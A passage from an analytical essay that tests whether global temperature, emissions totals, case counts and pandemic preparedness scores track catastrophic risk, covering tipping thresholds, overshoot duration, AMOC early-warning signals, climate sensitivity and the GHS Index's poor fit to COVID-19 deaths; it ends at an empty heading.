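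This argument is strongest against case counts and death totals, because these are samples of past losses and the sample usually lacks the events that matter most. Emissions, temperature and warhead totals are not samples of losses. Warming of 10 °C would show up in the temperature record, but we cannot infer the chance of reaching it from today's temperature. For these metrics, a shortage of past catastrophes is a less serious problem than unknown thresholds, missing causes and differences hidden by averages.

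## Global temperature and climate tipping elements

Global temperature is a weaker guide to danger because warming can trigger changes that then continue by themselves, and the thresholds for these changes are unknown. A tipping element is a large part of the Earth system, such as an ice sheet, that can shift to a different state once it passes a threshold. A positive feedback, in which a change produces more of the same change, drives the shift. For example, the surface of the Greenland ice sheet is cold because it is high. Melting lowers the surface into warmer air, which causes more melting. While the loss is small, snowfall can balance it and the ice sheet settles at a smaller size. Once the surface drops below a critical elevation, the ice sheet keeps shrinking even if global warming stops.

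### Thresholds, response times and other drivers

*Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay et al., 2025), a section of the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, reviews the current evidence on tipping thresholds. *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert et al., 2026) lists response times (how long an element takes to change state once it starts to tip).

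| Tipping element | Threshold (range) | Response time (range) | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 °C (1.0–1.5 °C) | 10 years | Overfishing, pollution, acidification |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3.4 °C) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | Soot on the ice |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | Uncertain | 50 years (15–300) | Fresh water, speed of warming |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (1.5–6.0 °C) | 100 years (50–200) | Deforestation, fire |

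Warming is now about 1.4 °C, according to CICERO's *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks*, a statement from one of the institutes behind the Ritchie study. (The 1.24 °C given earlier is an average over the past decade.) Coral reefs are therefore past the central estimate of their threshold and close to the top of the range. When the sea is too hot for too long, corals bleach, expelling the algae they live on, and many die if another heatwave comes before they recover. By April 2025, 84% of corals had experienced enough heat to cause bleaching in the event that began in 2023, compared with 66% in the 2014–2017 event.

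Reefs can suffer heat stress without collapsing. Ritchie and colleagues define collapse as living coral cover too low to support a reef's usual species, typically below 10%, with no recovery for a decade or more. About 14% of the world's coral disappeared between 2009 and 2018, and Abrams and colleagues had no final figure for coral deaths in the latest event. They also cite a review which found that researchers disproportionately cite the methods that project the largest losses. In laboratory tests, some corals could adapt to the warming that the Paris Agreement allows, but nobody has confirmed this on real reefs. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* concludes that reefs have reached their tipping point, partly on the basis that long-term warming will reach 1.5 °C within a decade. Less fishing and pollution would improve a reef's chances at any given temperature. Up to a billion people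 benefit from reefs, so losing them would be a disaster, but it probably wouldn't kill a large share of humanity.

Greenland's ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres. Abrams and colleagues raised the top of its threshold range from 3.0 to 3.4 °C but gave no new central estimate, and Ritchie and colleagues still use the older one of 1.5 °C. Part of the evidence comes from earlier warm periods. The ice sheet partly collapsed between 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, and it may have lost more about 400,000 years ago. The earlier period may have been slightly warmer, but Abrams and colleagues attribute the larger loss mainly to its length. A full collapse would take at least a thousand years, so people would have time to move, but it would be very hard to reverse. In one model, once melting in the south had raised the sea by 0.4 metres, full regrowth took tens of thousands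 of years with greenhouse gases below their pre-industrial level.

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense and sinks. Salt makes water denser, so when the current weakens and delivers less salt, less water sinks and the current weakens further. Fresh water from rain and melting ice also weakens the current by diluting the salt. A collapse could cool northern Europe by 3 to 5 °C and disrupt the West African monsoon. Because it could happen within decades, it is closer to a catastrophe than the loss of the reefs would be.

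In 2022 researchers put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation at about 4 °C, with a range of 1.4 to 8 °C. The Global Tipping Points reports now treat the threshold as uncertain and dependent on the path that warming takes, and they cannot rule out that the circulation has already passed it. Climate models project that the circulation will weaken by anywhere from 3% to 72% by 2100. Knowing that the planet has warmed by 1.4 °C therefore does little to establish how close the circulation is to collapse.

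The risk of Amazon dieback depends on how much forest people have cleared, which global temperature does not measure. Trees return rainwater to the air, and it falls again farther inland, so clearing in one place dries the forest in another. Abrams and colleagues lowered the bottom of the threshold range from 2 to 1.5 °C because of evidence that warming and clearing compound each other. In one modelling study, then under review, clearing 22 to 28% of the forest lowered the warming at which regional dieback began by about 2 °C, from 3.7–4.0 °C with no deforestation to 1.5–1.9 °C.

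That result may not hold, because a model that simulates individual storms found rainfall less sensitive to deforestation, though the simulation covered only a short period. Abrams and colleagues have high confidence that the forest can tip locally, but low confidence that it could tip across the continent.

### The 2026 overshoot study

Ritchie and colleagues, a group co-led by Nico Wunderling of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, expect warming to exceed 1.5 °C in the late 2020s or the 2030s. This may be an overshoot, a period in which warming exceeds a limit before falling back below it. They reviewed the literature and estimated how many of twelve tipping elements would tip at different levels of peak warming. They used the published ranges for each threshold and response time rather than running a new climate model. For temporary warming, they added a rule from the mathematics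 of simple systems about how long an element can stay past its threshold without tipping.

| Peak warming | If warming stays at the peak | If it returns to 1.5 °C within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | Three tip (33–66% chance) | No overshoot |
| 2 °C | Five tip (33–66%) | Three tip (33–66%) |
| 3 °C | Eight tip (over 66%) | Four tip (over 66%) |

The return from 3 °C is hypothetical because, according to the study, removing the necessary carbon dioxide is infeasible. Even the pathways that peak at about 1.8 °C or less and return to 1.5 °C by 2100 would require removing 7 to 10 billion tonnes a year, compared with about 2 billion now.

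Ritchie and colleagues conclude that five elements, and possibly eight, could reach their thresholds below 2 °C. The five with central estimates below that level are coral reefs, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, land permafrost, and the sinking of water in the subpolar North Atlantic, which is part of the overturning circulation. For the other three (mountain glaciers, boreal forests and the overturning circulation as a whole), only the low end of the range is below 2 °C. The study used the older minimum of 2 °C for the Amazon, which would be a ninth element under the 2025 report's minimum of 1.5 °C.

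These counts are rough. The study includes permafrost, although it also reports that permafrost probably has no single global threshold and thaws a little more with every increment of warming. The thresholds come from research on each element in isolation, but most known interactions between elements are destabilising. A count also gives the loss of the reefs the same weight as a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, so it does not measure catastrophic risk.

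### Why duration matters as well as the peak

A slow element can pass its threshold and still recover if the warming ends soon enough. The simplest equation for a system near a threshold is

dx/dt = x² + F(t)

where x is the state of the element and F is how far conditions are past the threshold. When F is negative, there is a stable state at x = −√(−F). When F is positive there is none, and x starts to drift towards collapse, slowly at first. Suppose that F rises and falls along a parabola, reaching a height h and staying above zero for a time T. The element recovers if hT² is less than 4 and tips if it is more. An overshoot that lasts twice as long is therefore safe only if its peak is a quarter as far above the threshold. Doubling the peak, by contrast, means shortening the overshoot by only about 30%.

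A hypothetical ice sheet has a tipping threshold of 1.5 °C. Scientists believe that an overshoot peaking at 1.7 °C would tip it if it lasted long enough, and that the time needed is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 250 years. Two warming pathways peak at 1.7 °C, but one returns to 1.5 °C after 60 years and the other after 140.

Risk on the shorter pathway = (60 − 50)/200 = 5%

Risk on the longer pathway = (140 − 50)/200 = 45%

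The peak and final temperatures are the same, but the second risk is nine times the first. Reducing the second risk to 5% without shortening the overshoot would require a peak less than 0.04 °C above the threshold.

Ritchie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off differently. In their example, doubling the distance past the threshold means cutting the duration to a quarter to keep the risk the same, so 0.2 °C for 25 years is as risky as 0.1 °C for 100 years. That would make the peak count for more than the duration, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that shortening an overshoot is arguably even more important than lowering it. The equation supports their conclusion but not their example. By the rule in their example, the longer pathway above would need a peak about 0.13 °C past the threshold to be as risky as the shorter one, which is still well below 0.2 °C.

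The importance of an overshoot's duration depends on how quickly the tipping element responds. Coral reefs respond within about a decade, so neither pathway would be short enough for a reef with the same threshold to avoid tipping. For the Atlantic circulation, a shorter overshoot may not always be safer. In simple models, the circulation can tip because conditions change too quickly, before they reach any fixed threshold, and some fast overshoots are more dangerous than slower ones.

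### Early-warning signals

Scientists who don't know where a threshold is can still look for signs that a system is losing stability. A stable system is like a ball in a steep bowl, which returns quickly to the bottom after a push. As the system approaches a threshold the bowl becomes shallower, and the ball takes longer to return. If x is the distance from the bottom, a simple model of this is

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + a random push

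where a, the lag-one autocorrelation, measures how closely each value resembles the one before. It rises towards 1 as recovery slows. Because the pushes are independent of the current position, the variance V of x must satisfy V = a²V + s², where s² is the variance of the pushes. This gives

V = s²/(1 − a²)

If s² is 1, the variance is 1.33 when a is 0.5 and 5.26 when a is 0.9, so the system fluctuates far more even though the pushes are no stronger. Stronger pushes would also raise the variance in real data, which is one reason to check both signals.

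Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used these signals to forecast when the circulation would collapse. Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used monthly sea surface temperatures from the subpolar North Atlantic between 1870 and 2020 as a proxy, subtracting twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. Variance and autocorrelation, calculated over a moving 50-year window, rose above their normal range around 1970 and stayed above it. They then fitted a model in which the circulation moves steadily towards a single threshold. In their preprint, the best estimate for reaching it was 2057, with a 95% interval of 2034 to 2128, if emissions continued as usual.

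The case for the forecast is that two estimation methods gave consistent results and that the model's curve fits the collapses in many climate simulations. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also acknowledged how little data they had, writing that the conditions for early warning were only "marginally fulfilled". They calculated that a 50-year window shows a significant rise in variance less than 50 years before the threshold, and that a rise in autocorrelation takes an even longer window to detect.

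The data are in dispute because different proxies give different histories of the circulation. Abrams and colleagues cite studies that suggest it has weakened by about 15% in 50 years, and another, based on heat exchange between sea and air, that finds no weakening in 60 years. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the global average sea surface temperature, where earlier researchers had subtracted it once. They chose the factor by calibrating to recent direct measurements, which cover only a small part of the 150-year record.

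The assumptions are a bigger problem, because the 95% interval comes from 1,000 simulations of the same fitted model and so leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Ritchie and colleagues warn that extending such signals into the future can lead to false conclusions, because the answer depends on how emissions and warming continue. The answer also depends on the type of threshold. In the model behind the forecast, the speed of recovery falls with the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold, but Lohmann (2026) shows in *Predicting tipping points* that in some simple models of the circulation it falls in direct proportion to that distance. If recovery has slowed to half its original speed over 75 years of steady change, the square-root rule puts the system three-quarters of the way to the threshold with 25 years left, while the proportional rule puts it halfway with 75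 years left.

A loss of stability also does not show what will happen next. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann 2025) uses a simple model with two regions where water sinks, each of which can shut down separately. The warning signals depend on what one measures, so it is hard to tell whether a partial or a full collapse is coming, or when. False alarms are also possible. In another simple model, from *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026), when tipping depended on the speed of change, the standard signals appeared even in runs that never tipped.

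van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, looked for a signal with a physical basis instead. They produced a collapse in a full climate model by adding fresh water, then examined the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. This reaches a minimum before the collapse, and observations suggest that the real circulation is heading towards it. When they applied the standard statistical signals to the same simulated collapse, the results changed with the period they analysed.

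This evidence is a reason to worry about the direction of change, but it does not establish when a collapse would happen. Abrams and colleagues, by contrast, describe simulations in which winds over the Southern Ocean sustain a weak circulation even under extreme warming, though those runs may be too short to show a later collapse. The 2057 forecast is best treated as one result from one model, and doubts about it are only weak evidence that the circulation is safe.

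### Temperature and the four tests

While the planet is warming, global temperature moves in the same direction as catastrophic risk. The expected number of tipped elements is three at 1.5 °C of long-term warming, five at 2 °C and eight at 3 °C. Temperature is a less reliable guide after it peaks, because an ice sheet can continue towards collapse while temperatures fall, as long as they remain above its threshold. The headline number would also improve during one of the worst outcomes, a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, because the collapse would cool the planet by about 0.5 °C.

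Global temperature is not very sensitive to tipping risk either. An ice sheet that takes thousands of years to melt would barely change the global average in the year it passed its threshold, and no established method can detect that moment. Temperature reflects warming, the cause that all four elements share, but not the speed of warming, deforestation or overfishing. It reflects fresh water only to the extent that warming produces it.

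Validation is the weakest part of the evidence for tipping thresholds. Lohmann points out that nobody has observed human-caused warming tip an ice sheet or an ocean current, so researchers can't test their methods on past cases as they can with earthquake prediction. Ancient climates provide some evidence, but they changed more slowly and for different reasons. Coral reefs offer the best chance of a real test because they respond within about a decade. If long-term warming stays above 1.5 °C for twenty years and most reefs still have plenty of living coral, the estimated threshold for reefs is too low.

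Temperature is still the best single driver to watch. As Lohmann notes, the suspected tipping elements largely respond to the same rise in greenhouse gases. Deforestation may be a better guide to the Amazon, and fresh water to the Atlantic, but neither is much of a guide to reefs or Antarctica. Abrams and colleagues sorted tipping points by temperature in their draft risk register because they did not think anyone could give reliable probabilities. Ritchie and colleagues are more cautious. They note that researchers often use global temperature because it is relevant to policy, although many elements respond to regional conditions.

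As with the IPCC's reasons for concern, temperature is more useful for comparing possible futures than for judging how close any one tipping element is to its threshold. Reporting the number of years above 1.5 °C alongside the temperature would account for duration without new measurements, but assessing the Amazon would still require a separate figure for cleared forest.

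## Emissions, climate sensitivity and extreme warming

Global temperature shows only the warming that has already happened, so people look at emissions to judge future warming. But the same emissions could lead to moderate or extreme warming, depending on how strongly the climate responds.

### Current emissions and projected warming

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, as summarized in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That is about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, but the uncertainty is 5.5 billion tonnes either way. UNEP therefore concludes that nobody can yet tell whether emissions rose or fell, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

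UNEP projects warming of 2.8 °C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6 °C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report, puts the most optimistic case, in which countries also reach their net-zero targets, at 2.1 °C. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7 °C under current policies, up from 2.6 °C a year earlier.

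Warming could exceed these figures. Climate Action Tracker normally gives a median, which warming is as likely to exceed as not. In past editions, UNEP gave the level that warming had a 66% chance of staying below. If it did so again, there is about a one-in-three chance of more than 2.8 °C, but the headline number doesn't show how much more.

Annual emissions are also a poor guide to how much carbon dioxide is in the air. The Global Carbon Project expects the concentration to reach 427.7 parts per million (ppm) this year, 54% above its pre-industrial level, even though fossil emissions are falling slightly. The concentration has risen by about 2.6 ppm a year since 2019, according to Forster and colleagues' figures. One ppm is about 7.8 billion tonnes, so roughly 20 billion tonnes a year have stayed in the air, about half of what people emitted. Oceans, plants and soils absorbed the rest.

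Cumulative emissions are still the better guide to warming, but the CO2 concentration also reflects how much carbon forests and oceans absorb. If they began to absorb less, the concentration would rise faster for the same emissions.

### Three lines of evidence on climate sensitivity

A doubling of carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts of extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and the planet warms until it loses that much more heat to space. If it loses λ more watts per square metre for each degree of warming, then

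S = 3.9/λ

where S is the climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from that doubling. With no feedbacks λ would be about 3.2, which gives 1.2 °C. Feedbacks reduce λ. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds are the least certain part.

Studies of these physical processes are the first line of evidence. Suppose they give a λ of 1.3 ± 0.5. The central sensitivity is then 3.0 °C, with a range from 2.2 °C (λ = 1.8) to 4.9 °C (λ = 0.8). The top of the range is 1.9 °C above the central value, while the bottom is only 0.8 °C below it. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used this asymmetry to explain why high values are so hard to rule out.

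The historical record gives a second estimate. λ is roughly the extra heat that people have trapped so far, minus the part the planet is still absorbing, all divided by the warming. Forster and colleagues' figures give a λ of (3.10 − 1.12)/1.37, or about 1.45, which implies a sensitivity of 2.7 °C. However, their range for the trapped heat is 2.35 to 3.83 watts, which implies sensitivities from 4.3 °C down to 2.0 °C. Much of that uncertainty comes from aerosols. Parts of the Pacific have also been slow to warm, which may make this estimate of sensitivity too low.

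Past climates provide the best evidence against the highest estimates of climate sensitivity. The IPCC estimates that the planet was 5 to 7 °C colder at the peak of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. If sensitivity were very high, the lower carbon dioxide levels and the sunlight reflected by ice sheets would have cooled the planet even more.

The true climate sensitivity has to fit all three lines of evidence, so the combined range is narrower than the range from any one of them. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) found a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. When they allowed for mistakes in their assumptions, the range widened to 2.0 to 5.7 °C. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely (at least 90%) range of 2 to 5 °C, with only medium confidence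 in the upper end.

*Global Warming in the Pipeline* (Hansen et al., 2023) estimates climate sensitivity at 4.8 °C, plus or minus 1.2 °C, largely because Hansen and colleagues think the ice age was colder than earlier researchers had assumed. Few assessments go that high, but if Hansen and colleagues are right, the upper edge of the IPCC's range is close to the central estimate.

### One concentration path, several outcomes

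Suppose that carbon dioxide rises from a pre-industrial 278 ppm to 600 ppm by 2100, about the level in the IPCC's middle scenario, and then stays there. Each doubling has the same effect, so the long-run warming from carbon dioxide alone is

S × log₂(600/278) = 1.11 × S

The full warming takes centuries because the ocean absorbs heat. It currently absorbs about 0.8 watts per square metre for each degree of warming (1.12/1.37). Adding this to λ gives a rough figure for warming around 2100. The last column assumes that a value outside an IPCC range is equally likely to be above or below it.

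| Climate sensitivity | Warming around 2100 | Long-run warming | Chance of a higher sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 2.1 °C | 3.3 °C | About 50% |
| 4 °C | 2.4 °C | 4.4 °C | About 17% |
| 5 °C | 2.7 °C | 5.5 °C | About 5% |

The central and high cases differ by about 0.6 °C in 2100 but by 2.2 °C in the long run. Most of the tail risk therefore comes after 2100, when the headline projections stop. That risk is partly avoidable, because the carbon dioxide concentration would stay at 600 ppm only if people kept emitting. If net emissions fell to zero, oceans and plants would absorb some of the carbon dioxide in the air and prevent much of the later warming.

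Weitzman gave warming of 10 °C a chance of about 5%. On this emissions path, that much warming would require a climate sensitivity of 9 °C. Evidence since he wrote has narrowed the likely range of sensitivity, and almost no climate scientist would now defend a chance that high unless emissions were much larger.

### What the emissions totals leave out

The feedbacks through which warming adds greenhouse gases to the atmosphere are real but so far small. The IPCC's central estimate, made with low confidence, is that thawing permafrost will release about 66 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 for each degree of warming. At 3 °C that would be around 200 billion tonnes, enough to add about 0.1 °C, and the top of the IPCC's range would add about 0.2 °C. Wetlands also emit more methane as they warm. Forster and colleagues cite an estimate that the increase between the 2000s and the 2010s was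 equivalent to 0.16 to 0.20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 0.3% of current human emissions. The Global Carbon Project found that the land's absorption of carbon weakened severely during the 2023–24 El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and then recovered, but it expects this year's El Niño to have a significant effect too.

Aerosols have a larger effect at present. Forster and colleagues estimate that greenhouse gases alone had caused more than 1.6 °C of warming by 2025, but that all human influences combined had caused 1.37 °C, because aerosols offset part of the warming. That cooling is shrinking as governments cut air pollution. After new rules on ships' fuel took effect in 2020, sulphur dioxide emissions from international shipping fell from 10.4 million tonnes to 2.0 million in one year. IGCC, the project that produces Forster and colleagues' annual paper,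 considers the loss of aerosol cooling the main reason warming has sped up since the early 2000s.

Emissions and heating can move in opposite directions. Wildfires were much less severe in 2025 than in 2024, which helped lower UNEP's emissions total. But less smoke meant less cooling. Human influence on the planet's heat balance grew by 0.13 watts per square metre in 2025, and the reduced cooling accounted for 0.11 of that.

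Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat the planet absorbs and the heat it loses, reflects all of these effects. Forster and colleagues estimate that it rose from an average of 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 to 1.04 in 2006–2025. The World Meteorological Organization found that it reached a record in 2025 and may have risen again in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *WMO Says Earth's Energy Imbalance Set a 2025 Record* (2026). If the atmosphere's composition stayed the same, the planet would have to warm by about another 0.8 °C to close a gap of 1.04 watts per square metre if climate sensitivity is 3 °C, or by about 1.3 °C if it is 5 °C.

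Scientists do not agree on why Earth's energy imbalance has grown so fast. Greenhouse gases and cleaner air explain part of it, but low clouds have also declined and now reflect less sunlight. If cleaner air caused that decline, the extra heating will end once the pollution has gone. If warming itself caused it, the clouds are a feedback, and climate sensitivity is probably higher than the central estimate. Myhre and colleagues (2025) argue in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the trend satellites have measured. This is evidence against mild warming, but it does not show that extreme warming is likely.

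### Whether temperature measures harm

Even if we knew the planet would warm by 4 °C, we would not know how many people would die. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Climate Endgame* that researchers have neglected this question. They define global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population and severely disrupting critical systems such as food supply. They cite studies finding that IPCC reports give too little attention to warming of 3 °C or above, relative to its likelihood. They want researchers to study how famine, extreme weather, war and disease could trigger one another, and to combine the results in an "integrated catastrophe assessment".

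Such a chain might start with maize, for example. *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar et al., 2018) estimates the chance that the four largest exporters all lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year. Unless breeders make maize more tolerant of heat, that chance is about 7% at 2 °C of warming and 86% at 4 °C. Such a year would mean high prices if countries held reserves and kept trading, but it could cause a famine if they banned exports or were already at war. Temperature affects the harvest much more than it affects how governments respond.

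In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess and colleagues (2022) replied that researchers have overused extreme scenarios, because thousands of studies rely on emissions pathways that now look implausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

Burgess and colleagues reasonably object to the emissions assumed in *Climate Endgame*. The paper warns that two billion people could live in areas of extreme heat by 2070, but that figure comes from a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, which leads to about 3.6 °C of warming by 2100. Current policies point to less warming. Moderate emissions could still produce extreme warming, though, if climate sensitivity is high. Studies of crop yields under extreme scenarios also rarely examine whether governments would survive the shortages.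 *Climate Endgame* makes a good case for research on that question, but it does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

The "hothouse Earth" hypothesis describes another route to extreme warming, in which tipping elements reinforce one another until the planet settles at about 5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. Christopher Wolf, Nico Wunderling and others revived it in the journal *One Earth* in 2026. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, reports that they list 16 elements that could tip, ten of which could add to global heating. They concede that there is "no precise answer" to whether humanity risks triggering this change. Swinda Falkena, a climate scientist at Utrecht University who was not involved in the work, considers it unlikely but serious enough to worry about.

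In an earlier paper on the hypothesis, *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*, Steffen, Rockström and colleagues (2018) estimated that carbon feedbacks would add about 0.5 °C by 2100 in a world that had warmed by 2 °C. Reaching 5 °C from there would take much stronger feedbacks, many centuries, or both.

Few people have estimated the probability of a climate catastrophe itself. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000, where an existential catastrophe means the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. His estimate is a personal judgement, and it excludes disasters that would kill a large share of humanity but leave survivors who could recover. The IPCC's probability of roughly 5% that climate sensitivity exceeds 5 °C rests on far more evidence, but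 it is a probability of warming, and nobody has a reliable way to convert it into a probability of mass death.

### Emissions and the four tests

Cumulative emissions are a good guide to the direction of risk, because more carbon dioxide means more warming at any plausible climate sensitivity. Other emissions figures can mislead. UNEP's "emissions gap" is the difference between what countries have pledged to emit and what a 1.5 °C pathway would allow. UNEP had to replace last year's pathway because it was no longer achievable. Rogelj calls the result "a smaller gap but a worse future", as the new pathway peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C instead of about 1.6 °C. The gap for 2035 is now 16 billion tonnes, but it would have been 25 billion against last year's pathway.

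Emissions totals are not very sensitive to changes in the risk of extreme warming, because losing aerosol cooling warms the planet without raising the total. Their coverage is even weaker, since they leave out natural feedbacks and how well societies would cope. Earth's energy imbalance would capture the physical factors they miss, but Forster and colleagues warn that space agencies are retiring the satellites that measure it.

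Projections of warming have been tested better than estimates of tipping thresholds. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published since 1970 with observed warming. Ten matched it, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. But the warming in that comparison was about 1 °C or less, so the results support the central estimates much more than the upper tail. They also do not test claims about how societies would fare at 4 °C.

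## Case counts, vaccine coverage and preparedness scores tested against COVID-19

Infectious disease specialists can check their numbers against a recent disaster, COVID-19, which climate scientists cannot do. In October 2019, just before the pandemic, researchers published scores for how well 195 countries were prepared for an outbreak. Two years later, almost all of them had a death toll to compare with the score. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, cite an estimate of 27.3 million excess deaths by June 2024, with a range of 19.3 to 36.3 million. Excess deaths are those above the number expected in normal times, whatever the recorded cause.

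### Case counts and reported deaths

A case count is the number of confirmed and reported infections, so it depends on testing as well as on the disease. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, collected figures for 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on 15 May 2020. Iceland had about 5,300 reported cases per million people and the United Kingdom had 3,400, but Iceland had 29 deaths per million and the United Kingdom had 495. Iceland had done roughly seven times as much testing per person, so its count probably included many mild infections of the kind the United Kingdom missed.

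*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared reported cases with estimates of all infections from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). By the end of 2021, countries had reported about 5% of the world's estimated infections. There was one reported case for every three or four infections in high-income countries, and one for more than 200 in sub-Saharan Africa. Countries reported 2.7% of infections in the first 100 days after their first case and 6.7% between days 300 and 500. If infections had held steady, that change would have multiplied case counts by about 2.5.

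Case counts also lag behind infections, because people take several days to fall ill, get tested and receive a result. Deaths lag by weeks. If case counts lag by nine days and infections double every three days, new infections are already eight times the level that today's count reflects.

Countries missed most deaths from the pandemic, even though deaths are harder to miss than infections. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, while countries reported about 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19. To calculate excess deaths, researchers use earlier years to project how many people would have died without the pandemic, then subtract this from the number who did die. The result includes people who died of other causes because hospitals were full, and it is lower where lockdowns prevented deaths from influenza or road accidents. Many poorer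 countries do not register most deaths, so researchers have to use a model to estimate even the number of people who died there.

### Vaccine coverage and a new virus

Vaccine coverage shows how close a population is to the herd immunity threshold for a disease that already has a vaccine. COVID-19 had none until late 2020, and even Singapore, which responded quickly, began mass vaccination only in January 2021. Until then, a country that had vaccinated 97% of its children against measles was no more immune to the new virus than one that had vaccinated 60%.

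There is only weak evidence that routine vaccine coverage matters indirectly, even though a country that vaccinates most of its children has clinics, refrigerators and staff that can deliver a new vaccine. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared an immunisation score with age-adjusted excess deaths in 183 countries. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly fewer deaths, but the correlation was only −0.14, which means the score accounted for about 2% of the variation in deaths between countries. The link became slightly weaker after adjusting for national income.

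### The GHS Index and the Joint External Evaluation

The immunisation score is a small part of the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index). The NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produce the index, which scores countries' preparedness for outbreaks out of 100. *Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2019 edition used 140 questions in six categories. Five of these are prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, the "risk environment", covers wider conditions such as government effectiveness and public confidence in government.

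The average score in 2019 was 40.2, and high-income countries averaged only 51.9. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand was 35th overall with 54.0 and 107th for detection.

The WHO's Joint External Evaluation (JEE) covers topics similar to those in the Global Health Security Index, across 19 areas, but leaves out the risk environment. It is voluntary and is meant to help countries find their most serious gaps. More than 100 countries have done one, according to the online magazine Think Global Health. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the two sets of scores, so a country that does well on one usually does well on the other.

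### The first comparisons with COVID-19

By late 2021 the United States, which ranked first for preparedness, had the highest death toll in the world, at more than 700,000, as Patel and Sridhar (2021) noted in *Toward better pandemic preparedness*. That total alone is weak evidence against the scores, because the country is very large and counted most of its dead. But the early studies that compared many countries were also unfavorable to the scores.

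Abbey and colleagues ranked 36 OECD countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. Countries with better GHS scores tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.41 between the two rankings, when a good index should have produced a positive one. Some of the data were clearly wrong. Recovery rates were below 1% for the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, which suggests missing records, and 124% for New Zealand.

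Haider and colleagues tested both indices against deaths per million in the first half of 2020. The correlations were 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE, so better scores did not go with fewer deaths, as expected, on either index. Baum and colleagues found a similar correlation for the GHS Index (0.35) using death rates up to 19 October 2020.

Baum and colleagues proposed ten reasons for the failure. They argued that the index put too little weight on geography and global connections, was biased towards rich countries, and did not properly assess health systems. They also argued that national wealth was a poor guide to performance, and that the index left out political leadership, national context (such as whether power was centralised), inequality, social security, civil society, and the gap between having a capacity and using it. The United States, for example, scored highly for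 training epidemiologists, but political interference kept its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from applying their science.

These explanations are plausible, but Baum and colleagues developed them after seeing the results and supported them with examples from individual countries. Vietnam and New Zealand, for instance, did well under centralised governments, but Australia did well under a federal one. The pattern that Baum and colleagues were trying to explain also came partly from how countries count deaths.

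*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19 Response Capacities* reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which examined mortality. Seven linked higher index scores with higher mortality, three linked them with lower mortality, and three found no link (one study is counted twice). This tally can mislead because studies that use the same incomplete death counts tend to share the same error.

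### Why the sign changes

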